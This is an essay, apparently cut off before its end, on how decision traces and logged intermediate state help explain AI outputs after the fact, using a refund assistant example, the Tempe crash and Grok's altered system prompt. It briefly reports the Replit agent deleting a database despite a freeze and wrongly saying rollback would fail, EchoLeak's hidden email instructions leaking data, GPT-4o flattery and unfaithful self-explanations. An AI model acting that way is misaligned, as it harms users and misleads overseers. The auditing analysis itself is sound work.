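# Decision traces and intermediate state in explaining AI outputs after the fact

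## What does it mean to explain an AI system's output after the fact?

Explaining an AI system's output after the fact means using whatever evidence survives to work out how the system produced it. People usually ask for an explanation because the output did harm or because they dispute it. Explainable AI, the research field that tries to make automated decisions understandable, spent most of the past decade on a simpler case, in which a model takes one input and returns one prediction. Methods such as SHAP and LIME score each feature of the input by its influence on that prediction. For example, a loan applicant's income might get a high score and her postcode a low one.

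Many current systems, called agents, pursue a goal through a series of steps, looking things up and running other software on the way. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations of agents with explanations of a classifier that makes single predictions. For the classifier, feature scores gave stable rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.86. For agents, the same methods could identify broad kinds of behaviour associated with success, but they did not reliably locate what had gone wrong in a particular failed run. Checking the record of the run against a list of behavioural rules did locate it, as judged by the language model that did the checking.

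### The system and the records it leaves

In an invented example, a customer asks an online shop's support assistant for a refund on day 25. The assistant refuses, although the shop's current policy allows refunds for 30 days. The assistant works in five steps. An order lookup fetches the purchase from the shop's database. Policy retrieval searches the shop's documents for a passage on refunds. A model call takes in the request, the order and the passage, and returns a decision with a draft message. A rule check, which is ordinary code, compares the decision with conditions set by the shop's staff. Finally, the assistant sends the reply. The customer sees only her request and the refusal.

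In an investigation, an *AI system* means one or more models together with the code, data sources, tools and people that turn a request into an output or action. The *model* is only the trained neural network. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) lists what a system's behaviour depends on besides its source code: the model version, instructions, retrieval configuration, tool definitions, runtime configuration and environment. Any of these can change while the code stays the same.

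The sequence of steps is the *pipeline*, and the ordinary code around the model, which builds its prompts, runs its tools and passes on its outputs, is the *scaffold*. Scaffolds can also cause failures. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a programming agent that fails to fix a bug because the scaffold does not pass on all the error messages. *Intermediate state* is anything passed between the steps or held in memory between them. In the refund case, it is the order record, the retrieved passage, the prompt the scaffold built from them, the model's draft and the result of the rule check.

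A *model call* is one request to a model and the text that comes back, including any reasoning text the model writes before its answer. Language models handle text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. The network uses all the tokens so far to compute a score for every token that could come next. Software picks one, often with some randomness, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out that so-called reasoning models run the same loop, with more of the justification written out. Each token becomes input to everything after it, so reasoning text can affect the answer. The caller mostly gets back text, and does not ordinarily receive the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while producing each token.

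Most software keeps *logs*, which are time-stamped entries that a component writes as it runs. The order database and the retrieval service may each keep their own log, and neither necessarily shows which entries belong to the same refusal. A *decision trace* is a structured, ordered record of the steps behind one output, with each step's inputs, outputs, configuration and links to earlier steps. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) compares it with distributed tracing, which follows a single request through the many services of a cloud application, except that a decision trace is used to reconstruct the path of a decision. The paper calls these paths causal, which is slightly too strong, because a link in a trace can show that the retrieved passage went into the prompt without showing whether it changed the answer.

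According to *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), a trace is adequate if someone can use it to rebuild both the decision and its context. That context often crosses company lines. For example, a shop may hold the order while an outside provider runs the model. For this reason, as summarised in *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), Singh, Cobbe and Norval argue that accountability requires both an inspection of the model and *decision provenance*, a view of how data flowed across technical and organisational boundaries. *Provenance* means the recorded origin of a piece of data or an action, including its sources, the component that produced it and the time.

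### What people want to know when they ask why

"Why did it refuse?" can ask for quite different things, and people slide between them without noticing.

Someone asking for an explanation may only want to know what happened, such as which order the lookup returned, which passage retrieval found, or what the prompt looked like once the scaffold had put it together. A record can answer these questions, and often nothing else can, since the database and the policy documents may have changed by the time anyone looks. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* uses the term "run transparency" for knowledge of a program as it actually ran on one occasion, on particular hardware with particular data. In one of her examples, cosmic rays corrupt a balloon-borne telescope's stored data by flipping bits. An engineer could not find that fault by studying the algorithm and the code, because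 it is in the stored data.

Knowing every step doesn't show which component made the difference. A *counterfactual test* provides that evidence by running the pipeline again with one element changed to see whether the outcome changes too. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave small open models 2,116 multiple-choice questions twice, once with an extra sentence reporting that a domain expert had concluded in favour of a particular wrong option. With that sentence present, three models chose the named option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. The run without the sentence is a necessary baseline because models prefer early options and picked the named option about 22 percent of the time anyway, so the raw rate would have overstated the effect.

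For the refund, the equivalent would be to swap in a different policy passage, or switch off the rule check, and see whether the decision changes. Such tests have a known problem: they can miss causes that overlap. If the model and the rule check would each have produced a refusal on their own, the refusal remains when only one is changed, and a careless tester concludes that neither mattered.

If a test singles out one component, the next question is why that component responded as it did. If it is the rule check, a programmer can read the code and find the condition. If it is the model call, no code states the condition, so the evidence has to come from the model's internals, which are also hard to interpret. Creel notes that someone with the input and the network's weights could follow thousands of artificial neurons through a classification, at least in a smaller network, and still not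 understand why the network classified the image as it did or how much each neuron contributed. Eftekharizadeh adds that an analyst can recover information from a network's activations even if the network did not use it.

A description of what an AI system did can leave open why it did it, as in the case of EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. A malicious email with hidden instructions could lead the model to reveal confidential data. According to Ezell and colleagues, the public advisories describe what happened but leave out the material needed to pinpoint how and why the agent complied. The model may have failed to tell the hidden commands from the user's own requests, or it may have registered them as malicious and complied anyway. Ezell and colleagues treat such causes as hypotheses, each of which needs particular records to test. For EchoLeak, they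 ask for detailed activity logs, the model's reasoning text, and documentation of Copilot's defences before and after the patch.

Evidence about how a system produced an output does not establish who is responsible for it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) ties accountability to identifiable actors whom a reviewer, regulator or court can question and who may face consequences. Records support that process but do not decide its outcome. If tests traced the refusal to one of the five steps, the shop would still have to settle who chose that step, who approved it and who owes the customer money. A legal right to an explanation, where one exists, likewise binds an organisation. Azarang also asks whether the evidence available when staff released the system justified releasing it. The answer can be no even if the system later behaves well.

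### Reconstruction and storytelling

The easiest way to get an explanation is to ask the system for one. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a database during a project run by the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, despite a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reported that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run unauthorised commands and had panicked in response to empty queries. It also said at first that a rollback would not work, but IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026) reports that a Replit spokesperson credited saved checkpoints with reversing the deletion.

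Some claims in that reply are easier to check than others. Anyone with the command history can check whether the agent ran the commands. The claim about the rollback could also be checked, and it seems to have been wrong. But a command history can't confirm or refute that the agent "panicked". A person might say that after such a mistake, and a model trained on human writing will produce similar statements.

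Asking the system about its output afterwards starts a new model call. If the refund customer asks the assistant for its reasons, that call may receive the conversation but nothing from the order lookup, the policy retrieval or the rule check. Even with the whole context available, as Eftekharizadeh observes, nothing guarantees that the computation behind the explanation involves whatever produced the answer. In the experiment with the expert's supposed verdict, three of the four models attributed their answer to that sentence in at most 1.8 percent of items, and the fourth did so in 6.4 percent. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reaches a similar view after 603 sessions with six frontier models, which had to match texts to their authors' ages and then explain their reasoning after seeing the right answers. It advises treating the explanations as plausible text, not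 as a readout of the process behind the judgements.

People also give sincere and sensible reasons that played no part in their choices, as Nisbett and Wilson showed in 1977 by asking healthy subjects about their preferences. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) takes that work as its model. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* uses this parallel to object that, since nobody can report the activity of their own neurons, it is unfair to say that language models cannot explain themselves merely because they offer reasons instead of mechanisms. This seems right about justification, and a customer may want a justification she can check against the policy. But an investigator who wants to prevent the next wrongful refusal needs to know what produced this one, and a good reason may have had nothing to do with it.

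Self-explanations also have some value as evidence. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that they helped other models predict how the explaining model would behave, and for the best performers they corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. This information about a model's tendencies can help in forming a hypothesis about a particular run, but confirming the hypothesis requires evidence from the run itself.

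A reconstruction, unlike a story, depends on evidence. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) proposes testing models' accounts of human choices by asking whether a narrator who knew only the outcome could have written something just as convincing. The same test applies to accounts of an AI system's output. Someone who knew only that a refund was refused could write "Your request falls outside our refund conditions", which fits almost any refusal. They would need the trace to state which passage retrieval returned and point to the entry that shows it.

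In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) built software that splits the user's goal into separate requirements and checks them against the agent's trace. At each step, it records whether the agent acted as though it had settled each requirement and whether anything in the trace supported that. It can mark a requirement as satisfied only by citing a particular action or observation. The software can therefore flag an agent that acted without support or ignored what a tool had returned. A model turns the report into prose only after these checks.

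For comparison, the same model received the raw trace and a request to explain it. Human raters judged 46 percent of these direct explanations unfaithful to the trace, but none of the explanations written from the checked reports. They also rated 73 percent of the direct explanations favourably for completeness, which is rather worrying because it suggests an explanation can seem thorough even when it misreports a trace in the model's prompt. The percentages are rough because the sample had only 32 traces from 12 questions, all of them question-answering tasks.

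### A weak claim and a strong one

People who recommend decision traces often call them a prerequisite for explanation. This can mean either the weak claim that some failures cannot be explained without a trace, or the strong claim that a good trace is enough to explain them.

The weak claim is easy to support, because a passing condition that caused a failure may leave nothing to find if nobody recorded it. Ezell and colleagues describe a support agent that looks up customers' orders through an interface with a usage limit. When the limit blocks the lookup, the agent gives generic advice, and by the next day the lookup may work again. Vineis and colleagues concede that their own method can explain only what the trace contains.

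It is less clear how many failures are like this. If a fault recurs whenever the same request comes in, it can be studied live, without a record of the original occasion. Azarang, who wants better records, grants that ordinary software provenance is enough when the model version is fixed, the prompts are in the code, the tools are static and the system retrieves nothing as it runs. The claim therefore needs to specify which failures, in which systems, cannot be explained without a trace.

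*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes an evidence record that includes the policy clauses behind each decision, and makes the strong claim that this lets an auditor answer "why was this decision made?" That may well be correct for a component that applies written clauses, such as the shop's rule check, because the clause is the reason for the decision. The shop's model call doesn't work this way, and its trace holds a prompt, a reply and perhaps some reasoning text. Chaduvula and colleagues call reasoning traces "necessary but insufficient", because they are the model's own account of its behaviour and can differ from what actually drove it. Matching them against the log of actions makes them more reliable, but doesn't show how the model produced its reply.

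Some causes of an output also predate the run that produced it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI hypothesized that several training changes, each beneficial individually, may have combined to cause the problem. Even a flawless trace of one sycophantic conversation would have shown only the prompt, the flattery and the model version, while the explanation would still have been in the training history.

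## Why are the input and the output not enough?

The weak claim is that some failures can't be explained without a trace. The argument is that several internal histories can turn the same input into the same output, and these histories need different repairs. Someone who has only the input and the output therefore can't tell which repair is right.

Explaining or correcting an output does not always require a record of the intermediate steps. If every plausible history would have left a recognisably different output, the output is enough to identify what happened. If one repair would fix the problem whichever history occurred, nobody needs to know which one did. A history is also unnecessary when the aim is only to put things right for one person. The shop can pay the refund customer as soon as somebody reads the current policy and her receipt.

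### Eliminating causes of the refusal

Suppose the shop's staff can think of three possible reasons the assistant refused a refund on day 25. Retrieval may have returned a superseded policy that allowed only 14 days. The order lookup may have returned a purchase date that was too early. Or the model may have received the right policy and date but misapplied the policy. Based on earlier faults, the staff estimate the probabilities at 0.5 for the superseded policy, 0.2 for the wrong date and 0.3 for the model. These numbers are invented. For simplicity, suppose also that exactly one of the three happened and that the rule check let the refusal through.

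Each cause needs a different repair. If the model used a superseded policy, someone has to remove the old document from the search index, and the shop owes money to everyone it refused between day 15 and day 30. Removing the document won't help a customer whose purchase date is wrong. In that case, staff have to correct the order record, or whatever process wrote it, and look for other orders with the same fault. If the model misapplied the policy, staff might rewrite the prompt, change the model or count the days in ordinary code.

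Bayes' rule updates these probabilities by multiplying each cause's prior probability by the probability of seeing the evidence if that cause had operated, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. All three causes are certain to produce a refusal, so the rule multiplies every prior by 1 and the probabilities don't change. The customer's message doesn't help either, because it is the same in every case. A manager who fixes the most likely cause will therefore fix the wrong one half the time.

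Now suppose a record shows that retrieval returned the current policy. The probability that a superseded policy was the cause drops to 0. The other two causes are equally compatible with that record, so they keep their ratio of 2 to 3, and the probabilities rise to 0.4 for the lookup and 0.6 for the model call. The most likely cause is now the model call instead of the document index. If another record shows that the lookup returned the correct date, only the model call remains.

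| Cause | Prior | After the refusal | After a record of the current policy | After a record of the correct date too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superseded policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong order date | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Model misapplied the policy | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |

The input and output can't narrow down the cause any further. The model may have miscounted the days or overlooked a sentence in the policy, and nothing recorded between the prompt and the reply shows which.

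The 1 in the last column is also reliable only if the list of causes is complete. If the scaffold had cut off half the policy before it reached the model, or the rule check had turned an approval into a refusal, the staff would be wrong to blame the model. A copy of the assembled prompt would help them detect missing text better than a log of what retrieval returned, because the copy contains what the model received. To detect a changed decision, they would need the rule check's input and result.

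The output can sometimes point to the likely cause without a record. Suppose the refusal mentions a 14-day limit, and that such wording has a probability of 0.9 under the superseded policy and 0.1 under either of the other causes. The probabilities then become 0.9 for the superseded policy, 0.04 for the wrong date and 0.06 for the model, and most people would check the document index first. So the argument from many histories is strongest when the output gives little detail, such as a bare refusal, a single score, or a car that doesn't brake.

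### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat, but the software was driving. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash largely from what the car had recorded.

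The software worked in stages. It detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It then classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", predicted the object's path, and planned the car's movement around it. Uber gave the investigators data from these stages and, at their request, a playback of the sensor and vehicle information, which they used to build a timeline.

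| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path | The car's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | No reaction |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still | No reaction |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still | No reaction |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | No reaction |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and the next lane | No reaction |
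| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | No reaction |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | No reaction |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Steer around the object |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Too late to steer; hold back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sound an alert and slow down gradually |

The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, at 39 mph, and braked only after it.

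The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. It predicted paths partly from where an object had been before, but it discarded that history whenever the classification changed. It therefore treated a person walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each either standing still or moving along the next lane. Even a correct classification might not have led it to predict that she would cross, because it did not predict this by default for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict a crossing only from her observed speed and direction, and only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

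When the software registered an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding the collision would have required braking harder than its limit of 7 metres per second squared. Uber, worried about false alarms, had designed the software to hold back braking for one second in such emergencies so that it could verify the hazard or the operator could take over. If braking within the limit still couldn't prevent a collision after that second, the software was designed to give an alert and slow the car gradually, without braking hard even to soften the impact.

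Without a record of what happened between the sensors and the brakes, an investigator would know only that the woman was in range of the sensors and that the car didn't brake hard. The software might have missed her. It might have detected her and predicted the wrong path, or predicted the right path and held back the brakes. The brakes might have failed to carry out a command. Engineers would need to look at the detector in the first case, the path prediction in the second, the braking rule in the third and the brakes themselves in the fourth. The log shows that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, that its path predictions were wrong for more than four seconds, and that the braking rule then used up most of the time left. Unlike in the refund example, two faults combined in Tempe. Uber later changed the software so that it kept an object's history when it reclassified the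 object and no longer held back braking.

Speed alone would also have been misleading. The car slowed from 44.6 mph to 40.5 mph between 2.5 and 0.2 seconds before impact. According to the log, it began to slow because its route included a right turn at the next junction, and the software had made that plan 3.6 seconds before impact. Without the log, the slowing would look like a late and weak reaction to the pedestrian.

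The log alone did not explain all this. An entry that reads "standing still" doesn't include a reason, and the investigators could interpret it because they also had a description of how the software treated reclassified objects. They also depended on Uber for the log. The Volvo's built-in modules had recorded some of the same data on the car's motion, and the two sets agreed, but those modules held nothing about how Uber's software had classified the woman.

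The NTSB did not need the software's internal state to reach some of its most important conclusions. It determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. The evidence of her distraction included video from a camera facing her, which showed that she looked down 6 seconds before impact and up again about 1 second before it.

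Volvo also simulated its factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber had disabled while its own software was driving. With ideal sensors, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle, and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Switching that system back on protects against many possible failures inside Uber's software, so nobody had to know which one had occurred to recommend it. But it wouldn't have shown Uber what was wrong with its own path prediction.

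The Tempe car ran an earlier generation of driving software. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, saying the company used to prefer explicit modules "because it was so much easier to debug". Tesla has since moved to an end-to-end design, in which engineers train everything from sensor data to driving decisions together. Such a network also has intermediate state, but it is largely activations and may not include an entry labeled "bicycle".

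Other companies keep some of that legibility. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the components of its model exchange embeddings, which are lists of numbers that get their meaning from training, but the model also produces explicit objects and road features that other software can check. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that it is hard to understand how purely end-to-end systems make decisions. Waymo competes with companies that promote such systems, so its view calls for some caution, though Elluswamy's remark about debugging is consistent with it. Understanding AI suggests that the designs may differ less than either side admits.

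### A changed instruction in Grok

In Tempe, the decisive state arose during the drive. Such state can also be stored in a system's configuration, where it affects one request after another without appearing in any of them.

On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) described one such question, from a baseball podcast that wanted a player's statistics. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, and that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The change was to the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the scaffold adds to every conversation.

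The baseball question and the strange reply fit several explanations. New training could have altered the model, a search could have put inflammatory posts into the prompt, or someone could have edited the instructions. Retraining the model would have been expensive and might have changed nothing while the edited instructions remained in place. Asking the chatbot didn't help. eWeek reports that Grok, in an exchange with CNBC, denied that anyone had programmed it to promote such ideas. To identify an edited prompt, an investigator needs a dated copy of it to compare with the time the odd replies began.

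xAI had such a date, and it reversed the change. But the public has only the company's account. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), xAI said that the change had circumvented its review process for prompts. Gizmodo called it a mystery who had made it. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February as well. The company then promised to publish Grok's system prompts, as IT-Online reports. This lets outsiders follow the changes, provided that the published text is the text the system is running.

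A system prompt is also an input to the model call, although the user doesn't supply it. Anyone who had kept the complete text sent to the model would have had the altered instruction. This raises the more serious objection that, with enough of the inputs, nobody would have to record what happened in between.

### When the state can be recomputed

Some lenders decide on loans with a scorecard, a fixed table of points. For example, an applicant might get 30 points for her income and 20 for her time in the job, and lose 15 for a missed payment. Her total is 35 and the pass mark is 45. If the lender keeps her application and that version of the scorecard, anyone can redo the sum ten years later, even if nobody stored the subtotals. They will get 35 again and see that she would have passed with 50 if she hadn't missed the payment.

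This objection shows that intermediate state doesn't always have to be recorded. If fixed rules produce the state from the inputs, and both the rules and the inputs have been kept, a stored copy of the state adds no information, though it can still be convenient or serve as a check on the recomputation. The record must then include the inputs, the configuration and the exact version of the code.

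The refund assistant is a harder case because its inputs include the order database and the index of policy documents, which may have changed since. If the shop kept full dated copies of both, recomputation might work for the lookup and the retrieval. Saving only the order record and the passage that those steps returned would usually take less storage, and would also preserve any glitch that a rerun wouldn't repeat. The model call adds another difficulty because the same prompt can produce a different reply the second time.

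Tools and memory add further inputs. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep details of a tool's state before, during and after an agent uses it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. They also point out that a browser agent's log, which consists of screen snapshots, may not record whether the user or the agent accepted a data collection policy in an earlier session. An investigator who reran the logged session from the user's request alone would start from different conditions without knowing it.

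The Tempe crash falls between the scorecard and the refund assistant. The car had stored its sensor data, and according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber later ran those data through its September 2018 software. Uber reported that the new version would have classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started to brake more than 4 seconds before it. Stored sensor data can therefore support a rerun months, and perhaps years, later. But this rerun tested a revised version of the software, and the result was reported by Uber itself.

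Rerunning the original version might well have reproduced the sequence of classifications, but investigators could have checked this only against the logged sequence. A rerun would probably still have left some questions open. A slight delay in communication between parts of the system kept the NTSB from establishing whether the car had begun its gradual slowdown before the operator took the wheel, and a rerun on other hardware would have its own delays.

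### Explanations from outside the system

Another objection is that it doesn't matter if the inside of a system is lost or unintelligible. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, proposes explaining a decision by describing a small change in the facts that would have led to a different decision. A rejected loan applicant might learn that her income was £30,000 and that she would have got the loan with £45,000. She can act on that, or dispute the figure, without knowing anything about the model.

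This works very well for a scorecard, and equally well for a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the lender keeps the network. It requires only a decision procedure that stays fixed and gives the same answer to the same facts. The objection therefore covers cases in which recomputing the intermediate state would be possible but useless, because the state would consist of uninterpretable numbers.

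An explanation based only on the input and output is less helpful for choosing a repair. The shop could resend the refund request to a test copy of the assistant, changing only the date each time, and might find that the assistant approves the refund up to day 14 and refuses it from day 15. The customer would then have a true explanation of the kind Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell describe, which is that she would have got her money if she had asked by day 14.

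If the assistant approves a refund on day 14 and refuses one on day 15, it may be applying the old 14-day policy. It may also be applying the current 30-day policy to a purchase date recorded 16 days too early, so that it treats day 14 as day 30 and day 15 as day 31. Staff can't distinguish these faults by varying only the day, because both give the same answer on every day.

A better test would use a different order whose purchase date is known to be correct. If the assistant approves a refund for that order on day 25, the old policy is unlikely to be the cause. Black-box testing can therefore narrow down the possible histories, and a tester who varies enough things may find the cause. But the tester needs some idea of which hidden factor to vary and a way to vary it from outside. A log entry with the purchase date would show directly whether the assistant had the wrong date.

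The bigger problem is that a test from outside examines the system as it is during the test, and the system may have changed since the failure. If the staff replaced the old policy overnight, the test copy will approve the refund on day 25, and nobody will learn why the assistant refused it. Once xAI had reversed the change to the system prompt, sending Grok the baseball question again could not have exposed the altered instruction. If a system has memory, testing can also affect later results, since a dozen trial requests about one order may leave a dozen conversations for the assistant to draw on in the next trial.

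Recorded state also improves counterfactual tests. With the passage, the order record and the prompt from the day of the refusal, the staff can start in the middle of the pipeline and change only the policy or only the purchase date. They couldn't make that comparison by running tests with different days.

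## What should a decision trace contain?

The shop's staff need a record of each step's input, output, version and settings to restart the pipeline in the middle. A short trace of the refusal might look like the table below. The details are invented, and in this example the superseded policy caused the refusal.

| Step | Parent | Seconds | Component | Received | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
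| 0 | None | 0.0 | Support assistant, release 5.2 | Message from customer 8841 on 26 June 2026 | Refusal |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | Order lookup, release 5.2 | Order 7730 | Bought on 1 June 2026 for £40 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.3 | Policy retrieval, index built on 20 June | Search for "refund time limit" | Refund policy, version 3: "within 14 days" (score 0.91) |
| 3 | 0 | 0.6 | Model call: asked for model M, answered by M-0514, temperature 0.7 | Complete prompt, stored as file 3a | Decision: refuse. Reason: "25 days exceeds the 14-day limit". Message: stored as file 3b |
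| 4 | 0 | 2.1 | Rule check, rules version 12 | Refuse, 25 days | Passed |
| 5 | 0 | 2.2 | Email service | File 3b | Accepted, receipt 90417 |

The trace suggests that step 2 was the cause, because version 4 of the policy allows 30 days. To confirm this, staff could rerun step 3 with version 4 in the prompt. Most of the details in the table are needed to answer a specific question.

### The prompt and the documents behind it

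The most useful item is probably the exact prompt the scaffold sent (file 3a). A template, such as "Apply this policy to this order: [policy] [order]", is smaller and easier to keep, but it doesn't show what the scaffold inserted, which might have been two conflicting policies or nothing at all.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe the same difficulty in tests of agents in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. The instructions come from the test, the scaffold and the model's provider, so it can be hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent received. If the shop's provider adds instructions, the shop's copy of the prompt contains only what the shop sent.

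The record of the prompt should include the tool definitions, which describe the tools the model can call. If the model didn't call a particular tool, an investigator needs these definitions to tell whether the tool was available.

A trace should record the retrieval separately, because the prompt contains the retrieved passage but can't show why retrieval chose version 3. If version 4 was missing from the index, someone has to add it. If it was there but ranked second, someone has to delete version 3 or change the search. To find out which happened, staff need the search text and the scores of the other candidates. They also need the text of the passages or an archived copy, because somebody may edit a document without changing its version number.

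If the assistant keeps notes on customers in memory, the trace should also include those notes as they stood when the model call began, and any changes the assistant made to them afterwards. A copy from the following week may well include a note about the refusal itself, which didn't exist when the call began.

### Versions and settings

Developers often ask for a model by a general name and let the provider choose the current version. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open-source standard for monitoring software, therefore has separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered, such as gpt-4 and gpt-4-0613. If a trace keeps only the general name, nobody can tell whether a run of complaints began with a new model.

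The prompt template and the scaffold's code also need version numbers, because staff can edit either without changing the model. Ezell and colleagues recommend a change log for every new version, covering training data and learning methods as well as code. Investigators can use the dates in such a log to find a change like the one to Grok's prompt.

Sampling settings control how randomly the software picks each token. The main one is temperature, T. If the network gives a token the score s, the software picks it with probability proportional to e^(s/T). Suppose the refund decision depends on one word, which can only be "approve" or "refuse", and the network scores "approve" 1 point higher. The probability of a refusal is then 1/(1 + e^(1/T)), or about 27 percent at T = 1 and 0.7 percent at T = 0.2.

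So with the same model and prompt, the assistant would refuse about one customer in four at the first setting and about one in 150 at the second. Staff who reran the prompt at the wrong temperature would badly misjudge how common the fault is. Some providers also accept a *seed*, a number that fixes the starting point of the random choices. Reusing the seed helps only partly, since OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely" to return the same result.

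The trace should record the maximum reply length and why the model stopped, because a reply that hit the limit may have ended just before an important sentence.

### What the tools and the model returned

The inputs to a tool, called arguments, show what request the scaffold sent it. If the lookup returned a purchase date that was too early, the arguments show whether the assistant looked up someone else's order or the right order contained a wrong date.

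The trace should record the tool's result as raw text. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) mentions a case from AgentHarm, a test of whether agents comply with harmful requests. Some error messages included a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was being tested, and researchers noticed only later. A log that shortened each of those messages to "file not found" would have hidden the clue.

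The trace should also record the model's raw output. The scaffold usually has to parse this text into something ordinary code can use. Suppose the model writes "approve, subject to receipt", but the parser accepts only "approve" or "refuse" and treats anything else as "refuse". Staff who saw only the parsed decision would blame the model for a fault in the parser.

### Checks, approvals and effects

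To interpret the "Passed" result from the rule check at step 4, an investigator also needs the rules themselves. Version 12 might restrict only approvals above £100, in which case every refusal passes. The trace should list passes as well as blocks, so that a missing entry means the check didn't run.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a test's log should likewise contain the grader's input, its marking rules and its decision. Their case study is τ-Bench Airline, a set of 50 tasks in which an agent serves an airline's customers. Language models compared the agents' logs with the expected answers, and the researchers checked each task by hand. Together, these checks revealed faults in 25 tasks. In nine of them, the expected answer contradicted the policy given to the agent. Removing the faulty tasks raised the share of tasks solved in all five attempts from 20.8 to 40.0 percent, averaged across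 the 13 models. The scores alone would have led readers to blame the agents for errors in the test.

If a staff member has to approve each refusal, the trace should record what her screen displayed, what else she could have opened, and what she decided or changed. If the screen displayed only "outside refund period", her approval doesn't show that anybody checked the date or the policy.

A tool's reply can also differ from what the tool actually did. For example, a payment request may time out after the payment company has sent the money, and the scaffold then tries again and pays the customer twice. The trace therefore needs the outside system's receipt and, where possible, that system's state before and after the call. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with remote access to a user's computer that made unintended changes and left the machine unusable. A list of the agent's commands would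 help explain the damage, but the owner would need a record of the earlier state to undo it.

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, suggest that both the company running an agent and the company providing a tool could keep logs. The agent company's log may show more about how the tool affected the agent, and the tool company's log may show more about the tool's own impact. For the refund, the payment company's log would also be a check on the shop's log.

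Finally, each entry needs a time, an identity and a link to the step before it. The link is needed because clocks on different machines can disagree by more than the gap between two steps, so times alone might put the model call before the retrieval that supplied its policy. The identity should cover the customer's session, the component and the account whose permissions the component used, because if five assistants share one account, the account alone doesn't show which of them changed an order.

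### The model's stated reason

The reason in step 3 looks like the other entries, but the model wrote it, whereas software copied "version 3" from the retrieval results. The trace therefore shows that the model wrote "25 days exceeds the 14-day limit", but not whether that statement is true.

The reason field is still evidence of what text later steps, or a human reviewer, received. Staff can also check its two numbers against steps 1 and 2, and here both match. If the model had cited a 10-day limit that appears nowhere in the prompt, staff would have a strong lead. But a match doesn't prove that the model refused because of the limit.

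The order of the fields also matters. The model writes from left to right, and in step 3 it wrote the decision before the reason. Unless it had produced some reasoning text earlier in the call, its stated reason came too late to influence the decision. If the scaffold asked for the reason first, the model would at least have it in context when writing the decision, although it might have decided the same way without it. A label such as "reason stated by the model" would warn readers who see the field in a database next to the rule version and the purchase date.

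### Which causes each record can test

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes that records can test into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

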